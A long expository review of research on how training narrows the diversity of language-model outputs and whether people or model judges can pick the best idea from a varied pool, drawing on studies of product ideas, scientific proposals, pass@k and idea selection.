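Some of the lost diversity comes from removing wrong answers, which doesn't matter to someone choosing the best output. To measure how much, Karouzos and colleagues compared diversity among all answers with diversity among the correct ones. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83 per cent of the loss remained among correct answers, so most of it was real narrowing. The figure was 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics and under 10 per cent for HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

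The narrowing can matter even when most answers are right. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7 per cent of problems with one attempt, and Instruct solved 81.2 per cent. With sixteen attempts and a perfect check for correct answers, Instruct overtook Think, 98.2 per cent to 95.7, because Think's extra attempts mostly repeated its first.

Story writing has no such check. The effective number of distinct stories, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for Think and Instruct, yet a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. According to the web page *Generative AI mode collapse*, the problem persists partly because each answer looks better on its own, and readers notice the lost variety only when they read many answers together.

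### Do base models already converge?

Fortier and colleagues agree that uniform answers appear by the end of supervised fine-tuning, but they think fine-tuning reveals this uniformity rather than creating it. In Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, almost the same prompts had the most uniform answers after fine-tuning and after every later training stage.

To test the idea, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, on about a thousand general examples plus 30 metaphors in the format "[topic] is a [something]". None of the 30 covered the five topics they later asked about, but the model still favoured one image for four of the five. They then added one new metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the new metaphor used the image the model already produced most often, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of the answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1 to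 12 per cent. When they added the sentence "Time is a sandwich" with an explanation, the model did not adopt the sandwich image, and 48 per cent of its metaphors for time were rivers.

They also prompted three base models directly. Given "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot's reply might, 87 per cent of its metaphors compared time to a river. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 most often compared time to a thief, in 85 and 76 per cent of their metaphors respectively.

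These experiments are good evidence that base models have strong favourites, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning cannot add new ones. The model did pick up the sandwich-type images once the training set included five to seven copies, which is under 1 per cent of the examples. Commercial training sets contain millions of examples and could easily repeat a pattern that often. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of task on five topics, and fine-tuned only one base model on a small dataset.

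*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. Parikh asked 105 models for single words in 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and recorded the most common answer in each. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees. He then gave the same prompts to successive training stages of three open models. For each category, he took about six of the most popular answers and checked which one a base model gave the highest probability. This was the overall favourite in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise that percentage, but in the largest model, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo, it raised the favourite's share of the probability among those answers from 44 to 58 per cent.

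The base model therefore strongly influences which answer becomes most common, while fine-tuning strongly influences how much that answer dominates. In the large Olmo model, fine-tuning cut the entropy of the answers from 3.19 bits to 1.35, equivalent to going from about nine equally common answers to between two and three. The two later stages lowered it only to 1.09. Part of the drop during fine-tuning comes from the base model learning to answer questions at all, since Parikh had to sample the base models as raw text.

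Fine-tuning can also introduce an answer that the base model did not give. When prompted to "pick a word", the large Olmo base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After fine-tuning, "serendipity" was the most common answer, at 14 per cent, although later training stages reduced it to 2 per cent. The smaller models never produced it.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about the baseline. A base model imitates many kinds of writer, and its variety depends on which kind the prompt suggests. Post-training causes a large loss of variety compared with all the text the base model can produce. The loss is smaller compared with the same model already writing as a helpful assistant, but nobody has measured it across a range of tasks. Pretraining text may also contain a growing amount of chatbot writing, which would make new base models converge sooner. Fortier and colleagues suggest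 this may be why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge on one output.

Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied fine-tuning data would solve the problem, while Karouzos and colleagues recommend examples from more sources but expect that only a change in the training objective would raise the final level of diversity. Neither group tested this directly by fine-tuning the same base model once on narrow data and once on broad data of the same size and quality. The Olmo lines come close to such a test, but Instruct began from Think's fine-tuned model, so the effect of broader data on its recovery can't be separated from the effect of retraining. If the variety survives in the model and is only hard to reach, a different prompt might recover some of it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues designed verbalized sampling on that assumption. Their method asks the model for several answers with their probabilities.

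## Does a more varied pool contain better best ideas?

Recovering the variety that training removes is worth the effort only if the more varied pool has a better best item. Few studies have tested this. Meincke and colleagues compared 35 ways of prompting GPT-4 for product ideas, but they measured how different the ideas were, not how good. They left it to future research to show that "this diversity indeed leads to a better best idea". They also warned that diversity is easy to get by giving up quality. For example, a pill that makes students healthy, good-looking and smart would be very different from the other ideas on a list but impossible to make.

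The product ideas from fifty MBA students and GPT-4 allow a direct test because the pools differ in variety and every idea has a quality score.

### The less varied pool had the better product ideas

Terwiesch and colleagues measured purchase intent by giving college-age Americans five possible answers, from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase", scored as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. About 20 people rated each idea, without knowing where it came from. GPT-4's ideas averaged 6 points higher than the students' ideas with a plain prompt and 9 points higher when the prompt included successful examples. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

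GPT-4 produced 35 of the top 40 ideas, 20 of them from the prompt with examples. Of all GPT-4's ideas, 17.5 per cent reached the top tenth, compared with 2.5 per cent of the students'. If ideas are independent draws, ten GPT-4 ideas have an 85 per cent chance of including at least one in the top tenth, compared with 22 per cent for ten student ideas.

A higher mean alone could produce GPT-4's sevenfold advantage at the top, without any special ability to generate outstanding ideas. Two bell curves with equal spreads give the same split if their means are about one standard deviation apart. GPT-4's lead was also similar across the distribution: 10.6 points at the 5th percentile, 5.8 at the median, 8.6 at the 75th and 8.0 at the 90th. Terwiesch and colleagues describe this as closer to a broad upward shift than to an extra supply of top ideas.

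In *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen*, an earlier report on this comparison, some of the same researchers (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, 2023) argued that a language model's unreliability would help it in brainstorming by making the quality of its ideas vary more. Their abstract reports that GPT-4's ideas had "higher variance in quality" than the students'. The 2026 paper gives almost the same means but describes the spread of quality in the three pools as comparable.

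On either account, GPT-4's ideas were much more alike in content than the students', but their quality varied at least as much. Ideas for the same kind of product can still differ widely in quality: forty storage products for a dorm room can range from clever to pointless.

The measured spreads are also quite noisy. In a second experiment, Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas and asked new raters to score both versions, with no rater seeing the same idea twice. The scores of the originals and the rewrites correlated at only 0.53, so much of the variation in an idea's score comes from its wording or from who rated it. This noise adds about the same amount to every group, so it could hide a modest difference in the true spreads.

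The rewriting tested whether GPT-4 had won by writing better sales copy. It copied the style of GPT-4's own ideas, with an instruction not to add details. Purchase intent rose by 0.9 points (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.3), so better writing can't account for a gap of 6 to 9 points. Terwiesch and colleagues add that MBA students are unusually good at pitching, so GPT-4's prose might give it a larger advantage over ordinary people.

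This experiment also shows that purchase-intent scores can shift a lot between panels. The same 200 student ideas averaged about 40 per cent with the first panel and 56 per cent with the second, a bigger difference than the one between the students and GPT-4. Both the raters and the other ideas rated alongside the student ideas had changed. Scores from different panels therefore can't show which source is better.

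In a third experiment, another panel rated how novel each idea was compared with products they had seen. The students' ideas averaged 40.6 per cent, against 36.7 and 36.1 per cent for the two GPT-4 groups. Terwiesch and colleagues then split all 400 ideas at the median of each rating:

| Purchase intent | Novelty | Students' ideas | GPT-4's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 48 | 48 |
| High | Low | 30 | 74 |
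| Low | High | 69 | 34 |
| Low | Low | 53 | 44 |

The two pools had equally many products that were both appealing and unusual. GPT-4's extra appealing products were all of a familiar kind, and the students' extra novel products were mostly ones that few people wanted. But "high" means only above the median, so the table doesn't show which pool had the best product that was also new.

### Student ideas that no model idea resembled

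If variety helps by reaching good ideas that a model misses, some of the best student ideas should be far from anything GPT-4 proposed. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each student idea to the nearest GPT-4 idea and found that the more distant ideas were worse on average, with purchase intent falling by about 2.9 points for every 0.1 of extra distance.

Distance from GPT-4's ideas explained only 8 per cent of the variation in purchase intent. The regression describes the typical idea at each distance, so a few excellent ideas could lie far out among many poor ones without changing the slope much. Distance also had no significant relation to rated novelty, so consumers may already have seen an idea that GPT-4 didn't think of.

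Terwiesch and colleagues still argue that the loss of diversity matters most when only the best idea counts, because a model may overlook the areas where breakthroughs lie. Their data neither support nor rule this out, because a breakthrough is much rarer than one idea in ten and consumers reading a sixty-word description may not recognise it. Girotra, Meincke and colleagues defend the measure by citing earlier research that found average purchase intent predicts later value better than any other single indicator, and that about 15 consumers are enough for a reliable estimate. This is good evidence for ordinary consumer products under $50, but weaker evidence for ideas whose worth becomes clear only after development.

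The comparison also favours the students by giving both sides the same number of ideas. According to the 2023 paper, a person working with GPT-4 can produce about 800 ideas an hour, and a person working alone about 20. The expected best of 800 independent draws is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.9 for the best of 20. Repetition reduces this advantage, though perhaps not by much. When Meincke and colleagues had a later version of GPT-4 produce about 1,200 ideas in one session with a plain prompt, roughly 14 per cent were near-copies of earlier ones.

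For someone who wants an appealing, inexpensive product, the less varied source, GPT-4, was therefore better at every pool size the data cover. But the students and GPT-4 differ in much more than variety, so the result doesn't show what would happen if only the variety of GPT-4's ideas increased.

### Giving a model less information

Xu, Zou and colleagues came closer to such a test in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026). They worked with systems that propose scientific methods, write the code and run it, so a program measures the quality of every proposal. They suspected that a full description of the problem pushes a model toward the standard approach each time, so they withheld part of the description.

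First, a model reads some version of the task, searches the literature and proposes an idea along with a paper that inspired it. Then a model reads the full task description and the idea, and writes the program. Only the first stage works with partial information, so the code still has to meet every requirement. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, wrote four shortened versions of each task. Xu and colleagues measured how informative each version was by how much it helped small language models predict the full description.

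The twelve tasks included ranking genes by how strongly their activity forms patterns in a tissue sample, planning a spacecraft's route to Saturn, detecting anomalies in data and forecasting the brain activity of zebrafish. Five models each made 112 proposals per task at every level of information. The utility of a proposal is its improvement over a reference method, divided by the largest improvement by any proposal on that task. A proposal that does worse than the reference has zero utility, so failures carry no penalty, as in best-of-N.

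Xu and colleagues also scored originality, by which they mean how rare an idea is among a model's own proposals. This makes it a measure of set diversity in practice. GPT-5.6-Sol sorted the 112 proposals into groups that express the same idea, and

originality of a proposal = 1 − ln(size of its group) ÷ ln(number of proposals)

Averaged over a pool, this equals the entropy of the groups divided by ln(112), so the published averages can be converted into an approximate effective number of ideas. The table compares the prompt with partial information to the same prompt with the full description, and to three prompts from earlier research. The last column gives the mean utility of the top 1 per cent of proposals, which in a pool of 112 is essentially the best one.

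| Prompt for the proposal stage | Originality | Effective number of ideas | Utility of the top 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial task description | 0.955 | 91 | 0.571 |
| Same prompt, full description | 0.926 | 79 | 0.524 |
| Find papers by analogy | 0.914 | 75 | 0.508 |
| Find papers in other fields | 0.871 | 61 | 0.531 |
| Find the most helpful papers | 0.598 | 17 | 0.530 |

Withholding information made the pool more varied and its best proposal about 9 per cent better. This is the clearest evidence that a more varied pool can contain a better best proposal, because the model and the number of proposals stay the same and the score comes from running code. The gain in utility is less certain than the gain in variety. The standard errors for utility are 0.041 and 0.043, about as large as the difference of 0.047, but both conditions use the same tasks and models, so the comparison should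 be somewhat more precise than those errors imply.

The last row is evidence against a simple link between variety and the best result. A model told to look for the most helpful papers produced effectively only about 17 different ideas, yet its best proposal was as good as those from prompts that produced 61 to 79. Across the bottom four rows, the more varied pools showed no sign of doing better. Only partial information did better, so something other than the number of different ideas must have helped.

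GPT-5.6-Sol's grouping is also imperfect. PhD-level researchers checked pairs of proposals that it had put in different groups and agreed that the ideas were distinct in only 73 per cent of cases. The effective numbers are therefore probably too high, although the error should affect all five rows in the same direction.

Xu and colleagues give a small model of why information matters. Each possible idea i has a score aᵢ for how strongly the task description suggests it, and

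probability of idea i ∝ exp(λ × aᵢ)

where λ grows with the amount of information. This is the same formula as for temperature, with λ in the place of 1/T. More information acts like a lower temperature and concentrates the proposals on the ideas that the description suggests most strongly. Xu and colleagues prove that variety cannot rise as λ grows. They prove that the best proposal gets worse only under a further condition, which is that better ideas are less strongly suggested by the task. If the better ideas are the obvious ones, the algebra runs the other way, and withholding information makes the best proposal worse.

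In a hypothetical example, a particular unobvious idea has a 2 per cent chance of appearing in each proposal, and giving the model less information raises that to 10 per cent. With 20 proposals, the chance that the idea appears at least once rises from 33 to 88 per cent. This helps a great deal if the idea is the best one available, but it does not improve the best proposal if the idea is worse than the obvious one, which appears in nearly every pool anyway.

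The condition is likely to hold on these tasks partly because Xu and colleagues score proposals against a reference method. For several tasks that method is an established technique, so a proposal that reinvents it gets no credit and good ideas must come from elsewhere. One successful program for the gene task borrowed a method that chemists use to find the lowest-energy path between two states of a molecule, and scored 0.918, against 0.853 for the best existing method. That program came from a full system that also screened proposals before running them. But in a comparison on two tasks, adding only the partial-information step to an existing discovery system also improved its final result.

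### A higher average with an unknown best

In teams of language-model agents, by contrast, quality goes up and variety goes down. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents discuss a topic in AI research and then write a joint proposal. Each kind of group produced 1,000 proposals, 50 on each of 20 topics. All the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V3, and differed only in the roles their prompts assigned.

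Of the five kinds of group, groups of experts from different fields produced the best proposals on average, scoring 8.50 out of 10, but also the least varied, with a Vendi score of 4.65. Groups of early-career researchers with no senior member had the lowest average quality, 7.88, and the highest Vendi score, 8.08. The expert groups therefore scored 0.62 points higher on mean quality, but their Vendi score was more than 40 per cent lower.

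Chen and colleagues conclude that the gain in quality does not offset the larger drop in diversity. But the 3.4 drop in the Vendi score and the 0.62 rise in quality are in different units, so comparing them requires deciding what the variety is for. For a person who will pick one proposal, the comparison depends on the quality spread within each pool, which the main results don't include. The break-even rule gives the difference in spread needed. With 50 independent proposals on a topic, m(N) is 2.25, so the early-career groups would have the better expected best proposal if their quality spread were at least 0.28 points wider. With ten proposals, it would have to be 0.40 points wider.

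That could easily be the case, since these are small differences on a ten-point scale. But the scale's ceiling complicates the comparison. If a group averages 8.5, its best proposals can score at most 1.5 points above that average, so they may cluster near the top, where the score can't distinguish a good proposal from a superb one.

The quality scores are the weakest part of the evidence, because DeepSeek-V3 both wrote the proposals and scored them. Chen and colleagues asked five PhD students to check the diversity measures, and the Vendi score agreed with the students 87 per cent of the time, but the quality scores had no such check. A model judge may give higher scores to the confident, conventional proposals that expert roles encourage. The early-career groups did score highest on workability, one of the nine separate ratings. The study is good evidence that a higher average can come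 with much less variety, but it doesn't show which pool contained the best proposal.

### Success within k attempts

On tasks with a right answer, a program can often check every attempt exactly, and nobody has to rely on raters. Researchers then measure success within k attempts, often written pass@k. This is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, then

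chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score is the average of this quantity over all the problems. The quality spread on one problem is √(p × (1 − p)), which is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds. Training that moves p from 0.5 to 1 removes spread and costs nothing. Training that moves p from 0.05 to 0 removes spread as well, but a user who makes many attempts loses the problem altogether.

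In an invented example, a base model solves 70 per cent of problems on half of its attempts and the rest on one attempt in twenty. After reward training, it solves the first group on nine attempts in ten and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 4 | 71% | 70% |
| 16 | 87% | 70% |
| 64 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is far better for someone who takes one answer. Extra attempts only repeat its earlier successes, so it can't improve beyond 70 per cent, and the base model catches up at four attempts.

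In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained using rewards from automatic checks, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt or a few, and the base models did better with many. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones.

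When k is large, a model can reach a short numerical answer by luck, because a few hundred attempts give it many chances. Luck matters less in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes a good set of tests. The programming results of Karouzos and colleagues, where Instruct overtook Think, support the same conclusion with only sixteen attempts.

Later work casts doubt on how general the limit is. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) continued reward training on a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider mix of tasks. They reported that the model then solved problems its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Reward training can therefore add new solutions as well as remove rare ones, and the balance seems to depend on how long it lasts and what it covers. The crossover Yue and colleagues found is a tendency in the training runs they examined and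 may not hold for others, so a user with a reliable checker should compare the two models at the number of attempts they can run.

Exact checkers also show that variety helps when it adds a correct answer. Most of a base model's extra answers are wrong, and most differ from one another in useless ways. The model's advantage at large k comes from the few problems where one of those answers is right.

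### What a different idea has to bring

All of these results fit a single calculation. Suppose an idea must clear some bar to be worth having, and a share h of a source's ideas clear it. The chance that N independent draws include at least one such idea is 1 − (1 − h)^N. Variety can improve this chance by raising h, as a wider spread in quality does when the bar is well above the mean. It can also help by making the draws less correlated, or by reaching a region where ideas clear a bar that no familiar idea does. If a prompt change moves ideas further apart in an embedding without doing any of these things, the pool's diversity score rises but its best idea stays the same or gets worse.

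The student products had distance without a higher h. In the scientific tasks, partial information seems to have helped because useful methods lay outside the usual ones and the second stage kept the quality of the programs acceptable.

Replacing familiar ideas with unfamiliar ones can lower the chance of finding a good idea, by an amount that depends on the number of draws. Suppose, in another invented example, that 5 per cent of a model's familiar ideas are good but only 1 per cent of its unfamiliar ones are. A user who draws five familiar ideas has a 23 per cent chance of getting a good one, and replacing one of the five with an unfamiliar idea cuts that to 19 per cent. With a hundred draws, replacing twenty cuts the chance from 99.4 to 98.6 per cent.

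Suppose instead that the standard is higher, so that no familiar idea meets it but 1 per cent of unfamiliar ones do. A user with a hundred familiar ideas has no chance of finding one that qualifies, while a user who replaced twenty of them with unfamiliar ideas has an 18 per cent chance. With only five ideas, one of them unfamiliar, the chance is 1 per cent. Someone who will look at only a handful of ideas is therefore better off with the source that has the better average, while someone who can screen hundreds can use a fifth of them for less promising kinds of idea and lose very little.

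## Can people or models pick the best idea from a pool?

Screening hundreds of ideas helps only if the person or program doing it can tell good ideas from bad ones. The rule that put source B ahead of source A from two draws onward assumes that the selector never makes a mistake.

### The formula for an imperfect judge

Selector accuracy, r, is the correlation within a pool between a judge's scores and true quality. Suppose both follow bell curves. An idea that the judge scores one standard deviation above the pool's average will then, on average, be only r standard deviations above it in true quality. The top-scoring idea of N is on average m(N) standard deviations above the mean on the judge's scale, so

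expected true quality of the chosen idea = μ + r × σ × m(N)

This formula describes a perfect selector when r = 1 and a random pick when r = 0. When r = 0.2, the judge rates its pick from a pool of 100 as 2.5 standard deviations better than the average idea, but the pick is only half a standard deviation better.

Many studies report how often a judge picks the better of two ideas instead of a correlation. For bell curves, the conversion is

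chance of picking the better of two random ideas = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

An accuracy of 0.2 means picking the better of two ideas 56 per cent of the time, 0.4 means 63 per cent, and 0.6 means 70 per cent.

Source A has a mean of 7.0 and a spread of 0.5, and source B has a mean of 6.8 and a spread of 1.0. If the judge is equally accurate on both, B overtakes A once m(N) exceeds 0.4 ÷ r:

| Selector accuracy on both sources | Draws B needs to overtake A |
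|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.1 | more than 10,000 |

The number of draws rises slowly at first and then very fast, because m(N) grows slowly. A mediocre judge barely affects the choice between A and B, but a poor one reverses it for most practical pool sizes.

The table assumes that r is the same for both sources. Suppose instead that the judge's score is the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, whichever source the idea came from. Then

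r = σ ÷ √(σ² + 2²)

which is 0.24 for A and 0.45 for B. B now needs only three draws.

| Draws | A, accuracy 0.2 | B, accuracy 0.2 | A, error of 2 points | B, error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 6.80 | 7.00 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.08 | 6.97 | 7.10 | 7.18 |
| 10 | 7.15 | 7.11 | 7.19 | 7.49 |
| 100 | 7.25 | 7.30 | 7.30 | 7.92 |

If the judge's errors are the same size on both sources, B's wider spread helps it both because its good ideas are further above its average and because they stand out more clearly from those errors. For accuracy to be 0.2 on both sources, the judge's errors would have to be about 2.4 points on A's ideas and 4.9 points on B's. That could happen if B's quality varies because some of its ideas are unfamiliar, and unfamiliar ideas are harder to judge. If accuracy fell from 0.2 on A to 0.1 on B, B's extra spread would not help it, and B would stay behind however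 many ideas the user drew.

Whether people make larger errors when rating unusual ideas depends on the task. Shoppers rating cheap household products probably make errors of similar size on all of them. Experts judging research proposals may well make larger errors on the unusual ones.

### How well groups judge their own ideas

Girotra and colleagues tested how accurately groups pick their best ideas, using 44 students from a product design course. In groups of four, the students came up with ideas for new sports and fitness products for students and, in a separate task, new products for dorm rooms. On one task the group worked together for 30 minutes. On the other, the members worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. After each session, the group had five minutes to agree on its five best ideas and rank them.

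The groups produced 443 ideas, which two panels then rated from 1 to 10. One panel of 41 MBA students trained in valuing new products rated the business value of each idea, with at least 20 ratings per idea. The other panel, 88 college students who were the intended customers, rated how likely they would be to buy each product, with at least 44 ratings per idea.

| | Together throughout | Alone first |
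|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 12 | 28 |
| Purchase intent, average idea | 4.58 | 4.93 |
| Purchase intent, five best by the panel's ratings | 5.30 | 6.20 |
| Purchase intent, five the group chose | 4.63 | 4.95 |
| Business value, average idea | 4.52 | 4.79 |
| Business value, five best by the panel's ratings | 5.18 | 6.03 |
| Business value, five the group chose | 4.77 | 4.63 |

Working alone first produced more ideas, better ideas on average, and a much better top five. Most of this advantage disappeared when the groups chose among the ideas. The lead in purchase intent fell from 0.90 to 0.32 points, and the lead in business value went from 0.85 points to a deficit of 0.15, which is small enough to be due to chance.

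The rank correlation between a group's own ranking and the panels' ratings was 0.16 to 0.18 for groups whose members had started alone, and 0.08 to 0.10 for groups that had worked together throughout. Girotra and colleagues conclude that starting alone improves judgement, but their figures show only that the higher correlations differ reliably from zero and the lower ones do not. That is weaker evidence than a reliable difference between the two kinds of group would be.

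The correlations may also understate how well the groups could judge, because ranking five favourites is harder than distinguishing them from the rest of the pool. But the chosen ideas were hardly better than the average idea in two of the four comparisons, and slightly worse in a third. These averages come from separate statistical models, so small differences mean little, but a group that could recognise its good ideas should have done clearly better than average.

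The students had only five minutes to judge ideas they had just helped to invent. The rankings members made of their own ideas while still working alone predicted the panels' ratings better than the group rankings did, so something about the discussion seems to have made their judgement worse.

### Choosing the feasible idea over the original one

Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who invented brainstorming, assumed that people who generate more good ideas will also choose better ones. Rietzschel (2005) tested this assumption in a doctoral thesis, *From Quantity to Quality*. Earlier studies had found that people who produced more ideas also produced more good ones, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.82. But Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe note in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* that the number of ideas had turned out to be unrelated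 to the quality of the ideas people selected.

Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is both original and useful. By that standard, people choose ideas no better than chance, according to *Facilitating Creative Idea Selection*, a review by de Buisonjé, Ritter and colleagues (2017). The main reason is that people favor the most useful ideas over original ones. They can judge originality fairly accurately when asked to rate it, so the problem is more their preference for usefulness than an inability to recognize originality.

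The experiment by Rietzschel and colleagues supports this explanation. People given a broadly worded problem generated more creative ideas but did not choose more creative ones. When told to consider originality, they generated and chose more creative ideas. In *After the brainstorm* (2009), the same researchers conclude from several experiments that a good pool is not enough without the right selection criteria.

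People become more cautious when a choice has consequences. De Buisonjé and colleagues describe a study in which Blair and Mumford showed people 72 ideas for funding. Those who could fund only five chose fewer original ideas than those who could fund every idea that deserved it. *Instructing children to construct ideas into products alters children's creative idea selection* reports a randomised field experiment in which primary school children chose less original ideas when they expected to build them later.

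Scientists show a similar preference. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked researchers to rate hypotheses that language models had written about puzzles from the researchers' own recent papers. The probability that a hypothesis was true predicted willingness to pursue it about two and a half times as strongly as its novelty or feasibility. The scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They knew an AI had written the hypotheses, which may have made them warier of the unusual ones.

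De Buisonjé and colleagues tried to make people bolder when choosing ideas. They asked 87 employees of the Dutch tax ministry to pick the five most creative of 18 ideas for improving train travel. Half of them first wrote about a personal value, then chose in a blue room with cheerful music, a large picture of a smiling baby and words such as "growth" on the walls. This group picked more creative ideas than the other half. But the other room had the words "safe" and "certainty" on its walls, so the difference may partly reflect extra caution in that group. We also can't tell from the experiment which of the changes mattered.

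The University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here's a way to overcome this* reports two experiments in which people who chose intuitively did better than chance and picked more original ideas than people who deliberated, but not more useful ones. *A Systematic Review of Creativity Evaluation and Creativity Selection Measurement Tasks* found no common method for measuring selection, which makes studies of it hard to compare.

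Preferring feasible ideas is a mistake only if the chooser needs originality. For cheap student products, novelty and purchase intent were almost unrelated, so someone who wants to sell such a product loses little by ignoring novelty, but a research funder looking for a new approach may lose a lot. People who avoid the unusual ideas in a varied pool also discard the ideas that made it varied.

### What a panel of customers adds

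A panel improves accuracy by averaging out its members' individual errors. If the scores of any two members correlate at c, and their errors are independent, then

accuracy of the average of k raters = √(k × c ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c))

In an invented example where two shoppers' ratings correlate at only 0.1, one shopper has an accuracy of 0.32, five have 0.60, and twenty have 0.83. Twenty individually poor judges can therefore do much better than a small group that has to reach a consensus.

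If shoppers are equally accurate on both sources, B overtakes A at six draws when one such shopper rates the ideas. When twenty rate them, B overtakes A at two draws, the same as with a perfect judge.

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between raters. If all the raters dislike unfamiliar products, those products will still get low average ratings. This is a reason to recruit likely buyers, since the company needs to know their shared tastes. Even so, a panel's accuracy here means agreement with what similar people would say on average, which may differ from what they would eventually buy.

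Girotra and colleagues also asked two graduate students who specialised in product development to rate every idea for feasibility, novelty, specificity, demand and overall value. The five ratings were correlated with one another and agreed well with both panels. But the researchers discarded every rating on which the two specialists differed by more than two points, so a single specialist would probably do worse.

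### Models as judges

A human panel has to read every idea, so someone with hundreds of ideas may want a language model to judge them instead. Several 2026 papers compared model judges with human judgments. *InsightPro* used three experts' scores for 72 research ideas from six systems, and *IdeaScientist* used two experts' scores for 50 proposals from nine systems. *Breaking Homogeneity* used human ratings of unusual uses for everyday objects, and *The Alien Space of Science* used experts' choices between pairs of research reports.

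| Study | Model judge's agreement with people | People's agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *InsightPro*, research ideas | correlation 0.59 (GPT-6 Astra), 0.43 (Qwen3.8-27B) | correlation 0.57 |
| *IdeaScientist*, research proposals | correlation 0.51 to 0.59 (best three judges) | correlation 0.56 |
| *Breaking Homogeneity*, unusual uses | correlation 0.57 to 0.64 | correlation 0.67 to 0.84 |
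| *The Alien Space of Science*, research reports | same choice 68% of the time | same choice 58% of the time |

On research ideas, the best models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but this measure slightly favours the models. *IdeaScientist* correlates the models' scores with the average of two experts' scores, which is less noisy than a single expert's score. If errors are independent, correcting for this puts the best three models' accuracy at about 0.60 to 0.70, compared with 0.75 for one expert. The report comparison covers only ten pairs, and the interval around its 68 per cent runs from 54 to 80.

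Choosing among a hundred ideas from one model is also harder than judging the samples of research ideas and proposals. Those samples mixed several systems, some much better than others, so a judge can score well by noticing which system wrote an idea. Selector accuracy means accuracy within one pool, where differences between systems can't help.

Bao and colleagues' 25,139 sets of ratings come closer to this setting, since each scientist compared hypotheses about the same puzzle. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on novelty, feasibility, probability or willingness to pursue. When the models chose directly between two hypotheses, they agreed with the scientist 53 to 61 per cent of the time, which corresponds to an accuracy between 0.09 and 0.34. Their choices also shifted when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

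These judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research) date from 2025, and newer models agree more closely with experts in the *InsightPro* results. The scientists also knew far more about their own puzzles than the models, which worked from a summary.

The models gave nearly every hypothesis a score in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists gave weak ones very low scores. Telling the models to use extreme scores barely helped. A compressed scale is harmless if it preserves the order of the ideas, but when a judge gives twenty ideas the same top score, the user has to choose among them at random.

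*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on pairs of research ideas taken from conference submissions, where the better idea was the one whose paper reviewers accepted. The best of 23 existing judges, Qwen3.8-27B with a plain reviewing prompt, chose correctly 62.8 per cent of the time, compared with 58.0 per cent for GPT-5.5. On a second set of pairs, where the better idea was the one whose paper gathered more citations, the best judge was correct 60.6 per cent of the time.

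These results probably overstate accuracy in a real pool, because Xin and colleagues left out pairs with close review scores. Reviews and citations are also imperfect evidence of an idea's quality. When people judged the ideas directly, their top choice matched the one implied by reviews or citations in 84.5 per cent of 200 cases.

Picking the best of four ideas was harder still. The best existing judge was right 36.6 per cent of the time on the conference papers, compared with 25 per cent for a random choice. Best-of-N selection requires telling good ideas from better ones, and most judges could only separate the worst ideas from the rest.

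### Originality and novelty

Models are better at judging whether an idea is unusual than whether it is new. *Breaking Homogeneity* found that its model judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with people more on originality than on usefulness or surprise. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about which of two research proposals was more original in 43 of 60 comparisons (about 72 per cent).

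Xin and colleagues tested how well four judges assess novelty by giving them 50 ideas from papers that were already public. None of the ideas was new, but the judges rated between 42 and 100 per cent of them as novel, depending on the judge. Intern-Atlas, a system that searches a database of papers, did worst. It found the original paper for 80 per cent of the ideas but still gave every idea a high novelty score.

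Model judges also tend to favour text written by models. In Bao and colleagues' study, DeepSeek R1 rated the novelty of model-written hypotheses at 7.30 on average and that of the scientists' own at 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them at 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings did not support such a gap. In Xin and colleagues' comparisons of human and model ideas, general-purpose reward models agreed with the experts only 8 to 41 per cent of the time, well below chance.

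A bias that raises every score in a pool by the same amount doesn't change which idea ranks first, so it does no harm when all the ideas come from one model. In a pool that mixes people's ideas with a model's, a judge biased toward the model's ideas may discard the best human ones.

### Training a judge on outcomes

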